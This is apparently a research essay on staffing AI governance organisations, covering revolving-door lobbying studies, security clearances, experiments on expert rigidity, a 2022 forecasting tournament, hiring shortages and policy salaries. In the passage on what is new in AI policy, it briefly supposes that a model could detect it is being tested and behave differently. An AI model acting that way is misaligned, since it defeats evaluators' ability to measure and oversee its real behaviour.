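Research that directly examines former officials' influence over enacted laws is recent. McKay and Lazarus (2023) described their analysis in *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying* as the first of its kind. They studied earmarks, which are sums that Congress directs to a named recipient, and lobbying by more than 5,000 US colleges and universities. Earmarks are convenient to study because each has an identifiable winner. But a university seeking money for a laboratory seldom faces an organised opponent, whereas a group seeking liability for AI developers will.

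The broadest evidence on contested policy comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed campaigns.

An earlier paper from the project, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), compared the opposing sides on each of a random sample of issues, using more than 300 interviews and information on over 1,200 organisations. The side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

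One of those resources was the number of a side's lobbyists who had recently been members of Congress, congressional staff or senior agency officials. The side with more of them got what it wanted on 55% of 40 issues, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Individual organisations with more former officials did slightly better on some measures, but the correlations were no higher than 0.06.

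Leech and colleagues describe a well-connected campaign that failed because it ran out of time. It sought to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. Nearly 100 groups supported it, it had hired a former White House counsel, and nobody organised against it. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it, and a later attempt to attach it to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill over unrelated matters. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the bill no longer had a realistic chance of passing.

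Resources can help each side without predicting which side wins. When one side hires well-connected lobbyists, its opponents tend to do the same, and the effects cancel out. Rich and poor groups also often join the same coalition, so they win or lose together. An AI governance organisation without contacts could therefore be at a serious disadvantage, even though hiring former officials gives no visible advantage on average. The research cannot show what would have happened if one side had stopped hiring former officials.

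Contacts probably count for more when the other side has few. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues note that business interests can get what they want when nobody opposes them, or when their opponents cannot contest every issue. The researchers found a large imbalance in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy succeeded in six of the seven cases where they had the advantage, and those seeking change succeeded in five of the 12 where they had it. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few long-established groups can still shape policy even if the two sides' total spending cancels out. Hiring a former lobbyist from one of these groups does not make a new AI governance organisation one of them.

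Having allies in government was a better predictor of success than money. Sides did somewhat better with support from committee leaders or department-level officials, but support from party leaders showed no consistent benefit. The administration's position had the largest effect. The researchers estimated that existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was.

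Clients pay a premium for people who have worked in the White House, but an organisation trying to amend a bill may get more from someone who knows the relevant subcommittee's staff. The findings about allies are correlations, which may arise because officials prefer to join a side that is already winning. Knowing an official is much less valuable than having that official's active support.

Lobbying often takes years, which is a further problem for anyone who expects a short window of influence. Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues within the first two years and on 40 within four years. On 62 issues, the lobbying had started before the study's first two-year period and continued after it. AI policy moved faster than that in 2026, but a well-connected hire can still spend 18 months on a bill that doesn't pass.

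### What a security clearance adds

A clearance is harder to obtain than a contact. People cannot apply for a US clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor that is itself cleared, must sponsor them for work that requires access to classified information. A nonprofit can be cleared only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it, normally because a contract requires classified work. Some research centres that work for the Defense Department qualify, but an advocacy group funded by donations usually has no such contract.

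The applicant, who must normally be a US citizen, fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and finances. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to trust the person. A secret clearance generally takes a few months, and in 2024 and 2025 a top-secret one typically took around eight months. Close relatives abroad or a complicated financial history can make the process longer. Agencies sometimes grant interim access sooner.

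When someone leaves a cleared job, their access ends. The government may still regard them as eligible, and a new sponsor can usually restore access without a full new investigation if the person returns within about two years and their vetting is up to date. After that they generally have to start again. Officials who left at the change of administration in January 2025 will reach the two-year point in January 2027. A president can also revoke clearances, as Donald Trump did for dozens of former intelligence officials in 2025.

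A candidate who advertises an "active clearance" may be offering a faster route back into government. At a nonprofit with no classified work, that person cannot read new intelligence about a foreign AI programme. Even people with current access may see only what their work requires. Many former intelligence and defence officials must also submit drafts for government review before publishing, which can delay urgent papers.

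The clearance is more useful if an agency wants the person as a part-time adviser or might soon hire them back. The experience behind it also keeps some value, since a former defence official knows how classified programmes work and which office handles which decision. But an employer can get that knowledge from someone whose clearance lapsed five years ago. A clearance also doesn't require seniority, and a 25-year-old analyst in a defence job can hold one.

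### Hiring for access that lasts

An organisation that wants contacts should ask candidates to name the people in the relevant offices who would return their call this week, and to say which of them will still be there next year. In December 2026 the answers could change within weeks, because Democrats are about to take control of Congress while the White House remains Republican. A former aide to an outgoing Republican committee chair may lose much of their access to that committee but still know people in the administration. An aide to the incoming chair may be far more useful in January than in October. Hiring two part-time advisers from different parties could be safer than hiring one famous person.

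Hiring an outside lobbyist is another way to limit the loss. Bertrand and colleagues found that outside lobbyists were more than twice as likely as in-house ones to have connections. A client can also end the contract when those connections stop being useful. But the lobbyist will have other clients, possibly including AI companies, and may care little about catastrophic risk.

Knowledge of procedure should last longer, because a committee's rules for amending a bill, or the steps an agency must follow before issuing a regulation, usually survive an election. The lobbying evidence for this is indirect. Lobbyists kept most of their revenue after losing their patron, but other contacts could explain part of that. Years of experience with formal rule-making are useful to someone working on a bill that would create a new regulator, but less useful for dealing with an export-control order that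 officials draft in private and issue within days.

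## Do experts adapt when the rules change? Evidence from experiments

One objection to hiring senior people is that they have entrenched views. Their knowledge of how a committee or an agency works is useful as long as the usual procedure applies. When it stops applying, they may keep following it, while a beginner who never learned it looks for something else. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied whether this happens, mostly with games and puzzles.

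### What becomes fixed

In 2010, the management scholar Erik Dane gave the problem its current name, cognitive entrenchment. His paper *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* defines it as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas. A schema is a mental structure that organises what someone knows about a subject and affects what they notice in a new case. A lobbyist's schema for a bill might cover who chairs the committee, what each sponsor needs and which clause they would trade away.

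*Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) summarizes Dane's account, in which people's schemas grow larger, more detailed, more accurate and more closely interconnected as they become experts. Constant use also makes the schemas stable. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov (2020) compares this to old software, where programmers may be unable to change one component because they have built so much on top of it. He admits the comparison is speculative.

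Dane's paper is theoretical, and he ran no experiment for it. He also thought that experts could avoid entrenchment by working in a part of their field where the problems keep changing, or by giving more of their attention to tasks outside that field. If he is right, someone who spent 15 years in government renewing the same grant programme every few years may be much more entrenched than someone who spent them moving from one emergency to the next. But Trinh pointed out in 2019 that nobody had tested either remedy, or measured entrenchment inside an organisation.

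Experts may have other reasons for not changing course. *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty* (Phan and Ngu, 2021) argues that people stick with what they know because certainty is comfortable. Trinh suspected that experts feel pressure to protect their reputations. In her small sample of healthcare professionals, a wish to prove their competence partly explained why experts were less flexible. Among those who described themselves as very humble, colleagues saw people with more expertise as more flexible.

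An employer would respond differently to each cause, because someone with fixed schemas may need varied work, while someone guarding a reputation may need a manager who tolerates mistakes.

### Bridge players and tax advisers

In the best-known experiment, Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only the surface of the game, such as the names of the suits. A deep change affected its structure by having whoever played the lowest card in a round, rather than the winner, lead the next one. This disrupts novices less because they plan less, while experts plan several rounds ahead and so depend on knowing who will lead.

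Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the deep change gave experts more trouble than novices, while surface changes hurt novices more. The experts still played better than the novices in the modified game, they add. Later accounts differ. Kilov writes that experts generally suffered more from any rule change, and Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes the change as one to the bidding. All three agree that experts had more trouble adapting, but none gives the size of the loss.

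An employer needs someone who performs well after the change, and an expert whose performance drops sharply from a high level can still do better than a beginner. In the worked example, three beginners would match the senior hire only after the senior hire lost four-fifths of their output.

If the window of influence might stay open for a decade, a permanent loss of about a fifth is enough to cancel the senior's advantage, the same as for weaker commitment. A senior who only needs time to unlearn old habits could take about eight extra months to do so and still match the new entrants on average.

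Tax advisers, unlike the bridge players, fell behind the beginners. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Everyone read a decided case and then worked on a new tax problem. For some participants, the case was analogous to the problem, so they could apply its reasoning.

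In the first experiment, a few people used the earlier case, and experience made no difference to whether they did. In the next two, the researchers tried to make the connection easier by having people work through the earlier case in a way that suited its later use, and by supplying more than one case. This helped the students use the cases but made the practitioners worse at using them.

The researchers traced the practitioners' poor results to the most experienced among them. These practitioners had applied one standard rule so often that it had become automatic, and the extra help brought it to mind, which interfered with the new reasoning. The less experienced practitioners benefited from the help, as the researchers had expected everyone to. Wiley describes the new material as a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and says the experts were less likely than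 novices to apply it correctly.

Popular versions of this result tend to be too broad. Practitioners did no worse than students in the first experiment, and more experience did harm only when something prompted the old rule. A rule the experts already knew interfered with their reasoning, whereas Trinh's summary attributes the interference to new rules.

Bilalić and colleagues object to using the bridge experiment as evidence that experts are inflexible. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which nobody in the experiment was an expert. They make the same objection to Wiley's experiments, in which people looked for a word linking three others. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse when the clues suggested a misleading baseball answer, but knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles. Kilov accepts that a field can survive some changes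 to its rules, as chess has, but urges caution because the changes to bridge were arbitrary.

The objection is fair to experts, but it doesn't help an employer much. If AI policy is a new game, a veteran of another field is not yet an expert in it and should not be paid an expert's salary for that part of the job. Experience may fail to carry over even if it does no harm. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice did not correlate with their performance on a simulator of the same kind of surgery, and only their time on that simulator made a difference.

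### Chess: the strongest players were the least rigid

Bilalić and colleagues designed their experiments to test experts within their field. They gave chess players a position with two ways to win. One was a famous five-move sequence that every serious player learns young. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The researchers told the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time.

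Every player saw the famous sequence first, then looked for a shorter one, usually for less than ten seconds. Whether they found it depended on their skill. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess, for most of these skill levels, how many players would find the shorter one.

| Level of player | Found the shorter win | Other experts' guess |
|---|---|---|
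| Grandmaster | 100% | no guess |
| International master | 50% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 59% |

The researchers then moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked. Every player who had missed the three-move win now found it. They had known enough to find it the first time, but the familiar solution had kept them from seeing the better one.

This is also the clearest measure of how large such a loss can be. When the familiar solution was available, experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who did not have it available. Candidate masters, for example, did no better than average club players, who ordinarily have almost no chance of beating them. A second experiment with more typical positions and different players found the same pattern, though skill made a smaller difference.

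In the tax experiments, the most experienced people were the most rigid, but in chess, the best players were the least rigid. This may be because the two studies measured different things. Marchant and colleagues compared people by experience, while a chess rating measures results against opponents. Grandmasters usually have many years of experience, but so do many mediocre players.

Policy work has no equivalent of a chess rating. Ten or twenty years in government show only how long a candidate has worked there, so an employer who screens for years of service could end up with either kind of expert. Trinh mentions an earlier suggestion that organisations use people with intermediate knowledge instead. The results for less experienced tax practitioners fit that suggestion, but the chess results do not, because candidate masters did far worse than grandmasters.

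### Specialists when a field speeds up

In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) tested whether specialists in theoretical mathematics fare badly when their field starts to change quickly, as they should if deep knowledge makes people rigid. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from their Western colleagues, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, much of their work suddenly became available in the West. This work transformed the areas where Soviet mathematicians had been strong and had much less effect elsewhere, so the researchers could compare specialists and generalists in areas that sped up and areas that did not.

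*The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, an earlier version of the study, reported that generalists performed best where change was slower and specialists gained the advantage where it accelerated. It argues that someone with deep knowledge of an area can understand and use new results sooner. Generalists benefit from combining ideas from several areas, which works better when those areas change slowly enough for them to learn.

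This counts against the simple claim that expertise is a handicap in a fast-moving field. But the influx of Soviet results did not change the rules of proof, so the mathematicians had to absorb new knowledge and unlearn little. The study also included only trained researchers, not beginners.

A former congressional chief of staff who moves into AI policy is a specialist in Congress but a beginner in AI. If AI is what is changing fastest, the specialist with the advantage may be a 29-year-old who has spent four years working on tests for dangerous capabilities. The study therefore gives more support to keeping people who already know AI well than to recruiting senior people from other fields.

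### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Policy experts face a different test when someone argues that their view of the world is wrong. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* cites Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that expert political scientists did not change their theories when events proved their predictions wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology for a tournament on threats to humanity's survival.

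The participants first made their forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. The tournament ran from June to October.

The median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument had done little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

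The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Those worried about AI, all of them domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other. One of the best events they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts.

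The superforecasters had earned their name partly by revising their views well, yet they changed their views no more than the experts did, so this does not prove that experience makes people stubborn. Both groups may also have already heard the main arguments, which would have left them little reason to change their views. The institute did not run the same exercise with beginners, so nobody knows whether they would have been easier to persuade.

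Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the experts had given this an 8.6% chance by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four questions about AI progress, including this one, the experts had given what actually happened an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

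Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and Todd later found the same of nearly all the forecasters he scored. The experts' knowledge helped them somewhat on AI, but across all the subjects in the tournament, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. People who had done well on the short-range questions were no more likely to hold any particular view of extinction risk, so the results do not show who was right about that risk.

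The tournament suggests that an employer who recruits a senior person sceptical of catastrophic risk should not count on changing their mind through reading and discussion. That person may learn the subject quickly and still think the danger remote, so it is safer to ask about their views before making an offer. The same caution applies to new entrants, although many of them have already chosen to spend a summer on a fellowship about AI risk.

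### Which parts of AI policy are new

Nobody appears to have tested AI policy staff directly, either by comparing veterans with beginners or by following the same people as the subject changed. Applying the experiments to them requires judging which changes in their work resemble renaming a suit and which resemble changing the rule about who leads.

A lot of AI policy work is ordinary government work described in new terms. Someone has to find a Republican co-sponsor, get a hearing scheduled and persuade appropriators to pay for the evaluators. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to propose rules, take comments and defend the result in court, as other agencies do. Someone who has worked on bank supervision will probably recognise a plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies, because bank examiners already work inside large banks. In the bridge experiment, surface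 changes like these troubled the novices more than the experts.

Other parts differ from what most regulators are used to. Rules for drugs or aircraft focus on the period before a company sells the product. An AI company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst risks may arise during that time. Someone experienced in drug approval might draft an excellent licensing scheme for releases but leave out internal use.

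Regulators also usually learn from accidents. Aviation rules draw on decades of crash investigations, but AI regulators can't wait for a series of catastrophes before writing a standard. Safety tests are a poor substitute for accident data if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. An official who has always asked for incident data before acting would need a different standard of evidence.

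Experience may also give people the wrong sense of pace. Someone used to lobbying campaigns that last for years has good reason to accept a weak bill now and plan to strengthen it in the next Congress. If the chance to influence AI policy has passed by then, that habit could leave the bill weak. However, a veteran who has been through a financial crisis or a pandemic may have learned to work faster.

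Some cases use an old procedure for a new purpose. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool many officials know well, against Anthropic. A former licensing official would have known which office handled the order and what the company could ask for. But that official would have had much less experience deciding whether a firm's domestic customers may use its product than deciding what the firm may send abroad.

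The chess experiments suggest that a veteran in such cases is most likely to go wrong by settling for a familiar solution that works. The familiar win was real, so the players had no sign that they had missed a better one. A policy veteran might similarly propose that companies report serious incidents to an agency. The proposal is sensible, Congress understands it, and it might pass. Nobody would then find out whether the same effort could have produced a stronger rule.

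Introductions to AI policy often compare AI with nuclear power, medicines or aircraft. These comparisons may help a beginner who has no other framework, but the tax experiments suggest they could lead someone who spent 20 years regulating medicines to fall back on habits that do not suit AI. That is a long way to extrapolate from tax problems, but an organisation could easily reduce the risk by giving such a recruit a description of how AI differs from medicines.

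A colleague who knows the technology might also notice when a familiar answer does not fit, which is one argument for mixed staffing. But none of these experiments tested pairs of experts and beginners, and a junior analyst who sees the problem may hesitate to contradict a former deputy secretary.

### Are former officials too rigid?

Some people in AI safety already treat the question as settled. When a public health professional with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in US federal, state and local government, was trying to move into the field, several people said that former government employees were a poor fit because they were too rigid and bound by rules. They said this in general conversations and about particular projects, but never about a specific job.

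One person replied that this may be true of some government offices but is wrong about public health, where staff often face new problems without enough information or money and have to design a response anyway. The same person complained that many AI safety jobs prioritise start-up experience without recognising that people learn the same skills elsewhere.

This account comes from one job seeker, who has an interest in the answer. Even so, Dane's theory supports the reply better than it supports the stereotype. A health department in an epidemic resembles the changing environment that he thought would keep experts flexible. An official or a private-firm tax partner who had applied one settled rule for two decades would be a more worrying candidate. Marchant and colleagues found their rigid experts in private accounting firms, which suggests that working for the government is a poor predictor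 of rigidity.

The stereotype may describe what government rewards better than it describes the people who work there. An official who ignores procedure can lose a court case or damage their career beyond repair, so many learn to follow it even when they can see a better way. Some of these officials may become more flexible in a job with different incentives. Others may have chosen government because they like clear rules, and an employer can't tell from a CV which kind of person has applied.

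A work test based on the chess experiments might show whether a candidate lacks knowledge or is stuck on a familiar idea. The employer would set a policy problem that has a passable conventional answer and a better, less familiar one, and ask for the best proposal. If the candidate gives the conventional answer, the employer would rule it out and ask again. A candidate who then finds the better proposal knows enough for the job but needs colleagues who will push them past their first idea. One who still cannot find it may lack the knowledge, which may take longer to fix.

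## Supply, cost and screening of experienced recruits

In 2025 and 2026, AI safety organisations complained that they could not find experienced staff, even though experienced professionals reported being unable to enter the field. Nobody has surveyed the whole field, so the evidence comes mostly from small sets of interviews and job notices.

### Too few people to supervise beginners

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers through a mentored fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation with enough money to hire more beginners may still be unable to take them on. It then hires only people who need little supervision. Employers also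 rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare.

Teichman described the findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical research, so fewer of them support the governance findings.

GovAI's figures suggest that the same shortage exists in governance. According to its job notice *Head of US Policy*, GovAI's fellowship attracts nearly 20,000 applications a year for a little over 100 places. Its US policy team had only six researchers, though GovAI hoped to expand it, potentially to dozens of staff. GovAI called the lack of a focused leader the largest constraint on those plans in Washington, so another hundred applicants would help it little.

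The shortage of supervisors is a shortage of senior managers who can improve other people's research. A lobbyist with excellent contacts may spend most of the week in Congress and have no time to teach anyone. The shortage is therefore a reason to hire for skill, but it has little bearing on whether to pay for contacts.

Teichman's interviewees said that governance candidates most often lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differs from the executive branch. The interviewees thought that much of this knowledge, including when to raise an issue and how to work with both parties, could not be learned from reading. A senior hire from government would already have it, but Teichman recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which would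 give newcomers some of the same experience.

### Junior work that AI can do

Automation may make supervisors even scarcer. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers got more out of AI tools than junior ones because they could spot and correct badly designed AI-written code. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more people with good judgment, interpersonal skills and the ability to direct AI systems.

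Policy work could change in a similar way. Junior analysts spend a lot of time summarising bills, taking notes at hearings and writing first drafts. If AI does most of this, a veteran who once needed two assistants may need none, which would weaken one argument for mixed staffing. Beginners who have never had a senior colleague criticise their own bad memos may also fail to notice when an AI system writes a bad memo.

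In the worked example, the three new entrants produce 33 units over ten years, but only 1.2 of those in the first two years. An employer would lose little if AI did that early work, but far more if beginners then took longer to mature because they had less to practise on.

Nobody has measured this effect in policy jobs. A reader who asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up was told that MATS had not specifically checked. The estimate of two to five years may also be too long, because forecasters have consistently underestimated AI progress.

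### What is known about governance hiring

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and found governance the most uncertain area. Some newer, unpublished data pointed to a strong need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. At least a few governance fellowships had plenty of applicants but left places unfilled, perhaps because too few applicants met their basic requirements.

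Zurek suspected that the choice between committed juniors and uncommitted seniors arises for most kinds of post, not only in operations, but had no figures to support this. Zurek had been in the field for four months and warned that the review relied heavily on a few prolific sources, especially MATS and staff at the funder Coefficient Giving. The review cites Teichman's interviews as evidence that senior researchers are scarce, so the review and the interviews are not independent evidence of that scarcity.

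The grantmaker who preferred to hire young people was explaining how to staff a funder, and gave two further reasons. Experienced AI safety professionals who move into grantmaking leave behind work that may be more valuable, and experienced people from outside the field have not always been good choices. These reasons are sensible for a foundation but weaker for an advocacy group, because a lobbyist needs to know senators, while a grantmaker can learn to assess proposals without those contacts.

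### A shortage of candidates, or of people able to judge them

Many AI safety employers seem to struggle to recognise the people they want, based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, and some had more than 30. Most came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences may be over-represented.

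One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. A hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who was unfamiliar with their earlier submission.

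In eight accounts, experienced candidates had interviewers who were still learning to assess the candidates' line of work. Some interviewers were early in their own careers or relied heavily on AI-written questions. Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. One employer tested candidates on one skill for a job that mainly required another.

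But the employers had some reason to be cautious. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Recruiters also met applicants whose CVs matched the job perfectly but who could not discuss the experience listed on them. A pool of 670 applicants may therefore include few good candidates, and recruiters may still overlook several of them.

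Hiring only familiar people also carries risks. In an earlier round of interviews with AI safety organisations, one participant described operations staff who had no operations background and whose work needed correction. Another described researchers who became managers out of duty and had to learn the job as they went.

Slow hiring is especially damaging when time is short. If the senior hire in the worked example took eight months to recruit and then six months to become useful, an 18-month window would leave four months of productive work. The hire would produce 1 unit instead of 3, about the same as three new entrants who started immediately.

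An employer could require fewer years of experience and put more weight on what the job needs. CivAI's notice for a *Director of Policy (Washington, DC or Berkeley, CA)* requires only two or more years in policy work, but also a strong network in government. A former junior aide with good contacts could therefore qualify. CivAI would still have to find out how good those contacts are, and an organisation without its own contacts in Congress may not know whom to ask.

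### Weeks or years to learn the field

The claim that a senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks is important because, if true, it removes the main delay in hiring from outside. One critic, who had run a small regional AI safety group, objected that people in the field have very different views of the world, and that someone can reduce those views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. The critic admitted making this mistake.

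The critic thought an employer could either hire a specialist such as an accountant without much regard for their grasp of the field, accepting that it might never promote them, or insist from the start on some commitment and an ability to understand strategy. Employers disagreed too. One thought a strong project manager would struggle to manage researchers without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more and the rest would take weeks to learn.

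Senior hires may need AI expertise for some jobs but not others. The AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group in Washington, wants its senior Senate lobbyist to have deep relationships in the Senate and lists familiarity with AI safety only as preferred, according to its job notice, *Vice President of Government Affairs*. Anthropic's notice for the head of its federal lobbying, *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations*, describes an operator and strategist who need not be a subject expert. GovAI, by contrast, wants its head of US policy to understand AI policy well, since that person will choose what researchers work on.

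A lobbyist who has studied AI for a few weeks could explain a bill to a Senate office and report back accurately, but would find it harder to judge a trade. Suppose the office offers to support mandatory incident reports if the bill no longer covers models that companies use only internally. Someone who sees AI mainly as a consumer product may think this is an excellent deal, while someone worried about losing control of a model before its release may think it gives away the most important part of the bill. The lobbyist can call a colleague before agreeing, but a new executive director may have nobody to call, and so needs to understand the subject much better before starting.

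### A proposal to recruit in mid-career

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 essay, suggests that mid-career professionals could learn enough from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. It argues that fellowships suit beginners, because established professionals will rarely leave a job for a three-month programme with a large pay cut and no promise of work afterwards.

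The proposed route has three steps:

1. Organisers pick people by their track record and invite them to a short workshop, without waiting for applications.
2. Those who want to change career receive a grant to pay for the transition.
3. Organisers match them with an employer, a co-founder or a team of advisers who know the field.

Praxis is the model for the first step. Its organisers used competition results to find champion debaters, invited them to two days of talks, and then helped those who were interested apply for jobs. The essay does not report how many took a job, so Praxis shows that such people will attend a workshop, but not yet that they will change career.

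Governance organisations could easily copy the method, because Congress publishes each bill's sponsors and a few phone calls would identify the aides who wrote it.

One critic of the essay thought some of the obstacles to entry might be useful because they select for committed people. The critic conceded that family obligations can stop even very committed people, but doubted that organisers could tell before a workshop who shared their aims. Another worry was that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy.

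The essay also advises organisers to cover many risks briefly and to leave out the field's internal disagreements. The critic accepted that a short programme can do little more than spark an interest. But the essay assumes that motivated people will learn about the disagreements on their own, whereas the critic thought most people need structured help to understand another worldview. So a weekend may be enough to recruit someone but far too short to prepare them for a job that involves strategy.

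The critic thought that very short timelines were the best argument for the proposal. If AI will soon improve itself rapidly, it may be right to accept lasting damage to the community for immediate gains, but people should make that choice knowingly. The damage from a single lobbyist is easy to limit by ending the contract, but it is harder to undo the damage if several weakly committed people have become directors and now do the hiring.

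### How employers screen for commitment

Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that mainly tested familiarity with the community. Employers asked which events and programmes candidates had attended, or listened for the right vocabulary. A former Senate aide who has worried about AI for years could do worse on such questions than a student who has attended three conferences. Candidates can also prepare answers to suit the employer, which makes the questions a poor measure of commitment or competence. One applicant had experimented with describing the same career differently, depending on which of the two the employer seemed to care about more.

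Sacrifice is a sign of commitment that is harder to fake. At least three of the experienced applicants had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours trying to enter the field. But how much people can sacrifice also depends on their savings. Three applicants said they could afford the transition but knew others who could not, and for seven, continuing no longer seemed sustainable. An employer that waits to see who persists will lose some committed people who can't afford to keep trying.

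Being willing to accept a nonprofit salary is a weaker sign of commitment in people leaving Congress than in people leaving industry, because many congressional staff would get a pay rise. A better sign might be what the candidate did when a cause they cared about became inconvenient for their boss or their career. Former colleagues can describe that, though contacting them takes more effort than asking the candidate about conferences.

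### What experienced people cost

The figures for Congress below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). For each job, the Service sampled up to 45 offices and counted only people who held the job for all of 2025. The amounts include bonuses and are in 2026 dollars.

The other figures come from job notices, so they are what employers offered, not necessarily what they paid. Anthropic advertised its two posts in autumn 2025, one of them in Anthropic's *External Affairs* (2025). Open Philanthropy advertised its *(Senior) Policy Advisor* post earlier, before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The figure for its more junior adviser includes a $23,000 retirement contribution.

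| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| House staff assistant, median | $61,643 |
| House legislative assistant, median | $80,110 |
| House legislative director, median | $122,657 |
| House chief of staff, median | $190,046 |
| AI Policy Network, director of legislative engagements | $110,000–160,000 |
| GovAI, head of US policy | $170,000–205,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, policy adviser | $184,093 |
| Open Philanthropy, senior policy adviser | $224,678 |
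| AI Policy Network, vice president of government affairs | $260,000–340,000 |
| Anthropic, external affairs | $265,000–295,000 plus equity |
| Anthropic, head of federal government relations | $345,000–460,000 plus equity |

Nonprofits can therefore compete with Congress on pay. A typical House chief of staff would earn about the same at GovAI and at least $70,000 more as the AI Policy Network's vice president. Senators' offices pay somewhat more, with a median of about $202,000 for a chief of staff in 2023, still well below the AI Policy Network salary.

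AI companies are much harder to compete with. Anthropic offered its external affairs staff equity and roughly the same pay as the AI Policy Network offers its vice president, while asking for five years' experience instead of eight. It also wanted people who shared its safety mission, so it competes for committed candidates as well as indifferent ones. For another post, which supported a government customer, Anthropic offered $320,000 to $485,000 and listed an active security clearance among the qualifications. That range also pays for other skills, but a nonprofit with no classified work would be bidding for cleared candidates against employers that can use the clearance.

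Lobbying firms may also be expensive to compete with, though the public salary figures are old. In Roll Call's *Street Talk* (2009), the founder of one firm put the cost of a big Democratic hire at $350,000 to $400,000 and advised people leaving Congress to aim to double their salary. Doubling a typical House chief of staff's salary today would give about $380,000, which is more than the AI Policy Network's upper limit. But Roll Call's *What's a Hill Résumé Worth on K Street?* (2013) reported that few aides could expect $500,000 and that firms were nervous about recruits who brought no clients. An AI nonprofit does not need recruits to bring clients, so it could hire good people whom those firms turn down.

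There is no general shortage of experienced people working on AI policy, but few would rather work on catastrophic risk for less money. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, overwhelmingly for corporate interests. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than four times as much as the year before, and that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million. Anthropic's spending alone would pay for about ten vice presidents at the AI Policy Network.

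### Hidden costs of hiring from government

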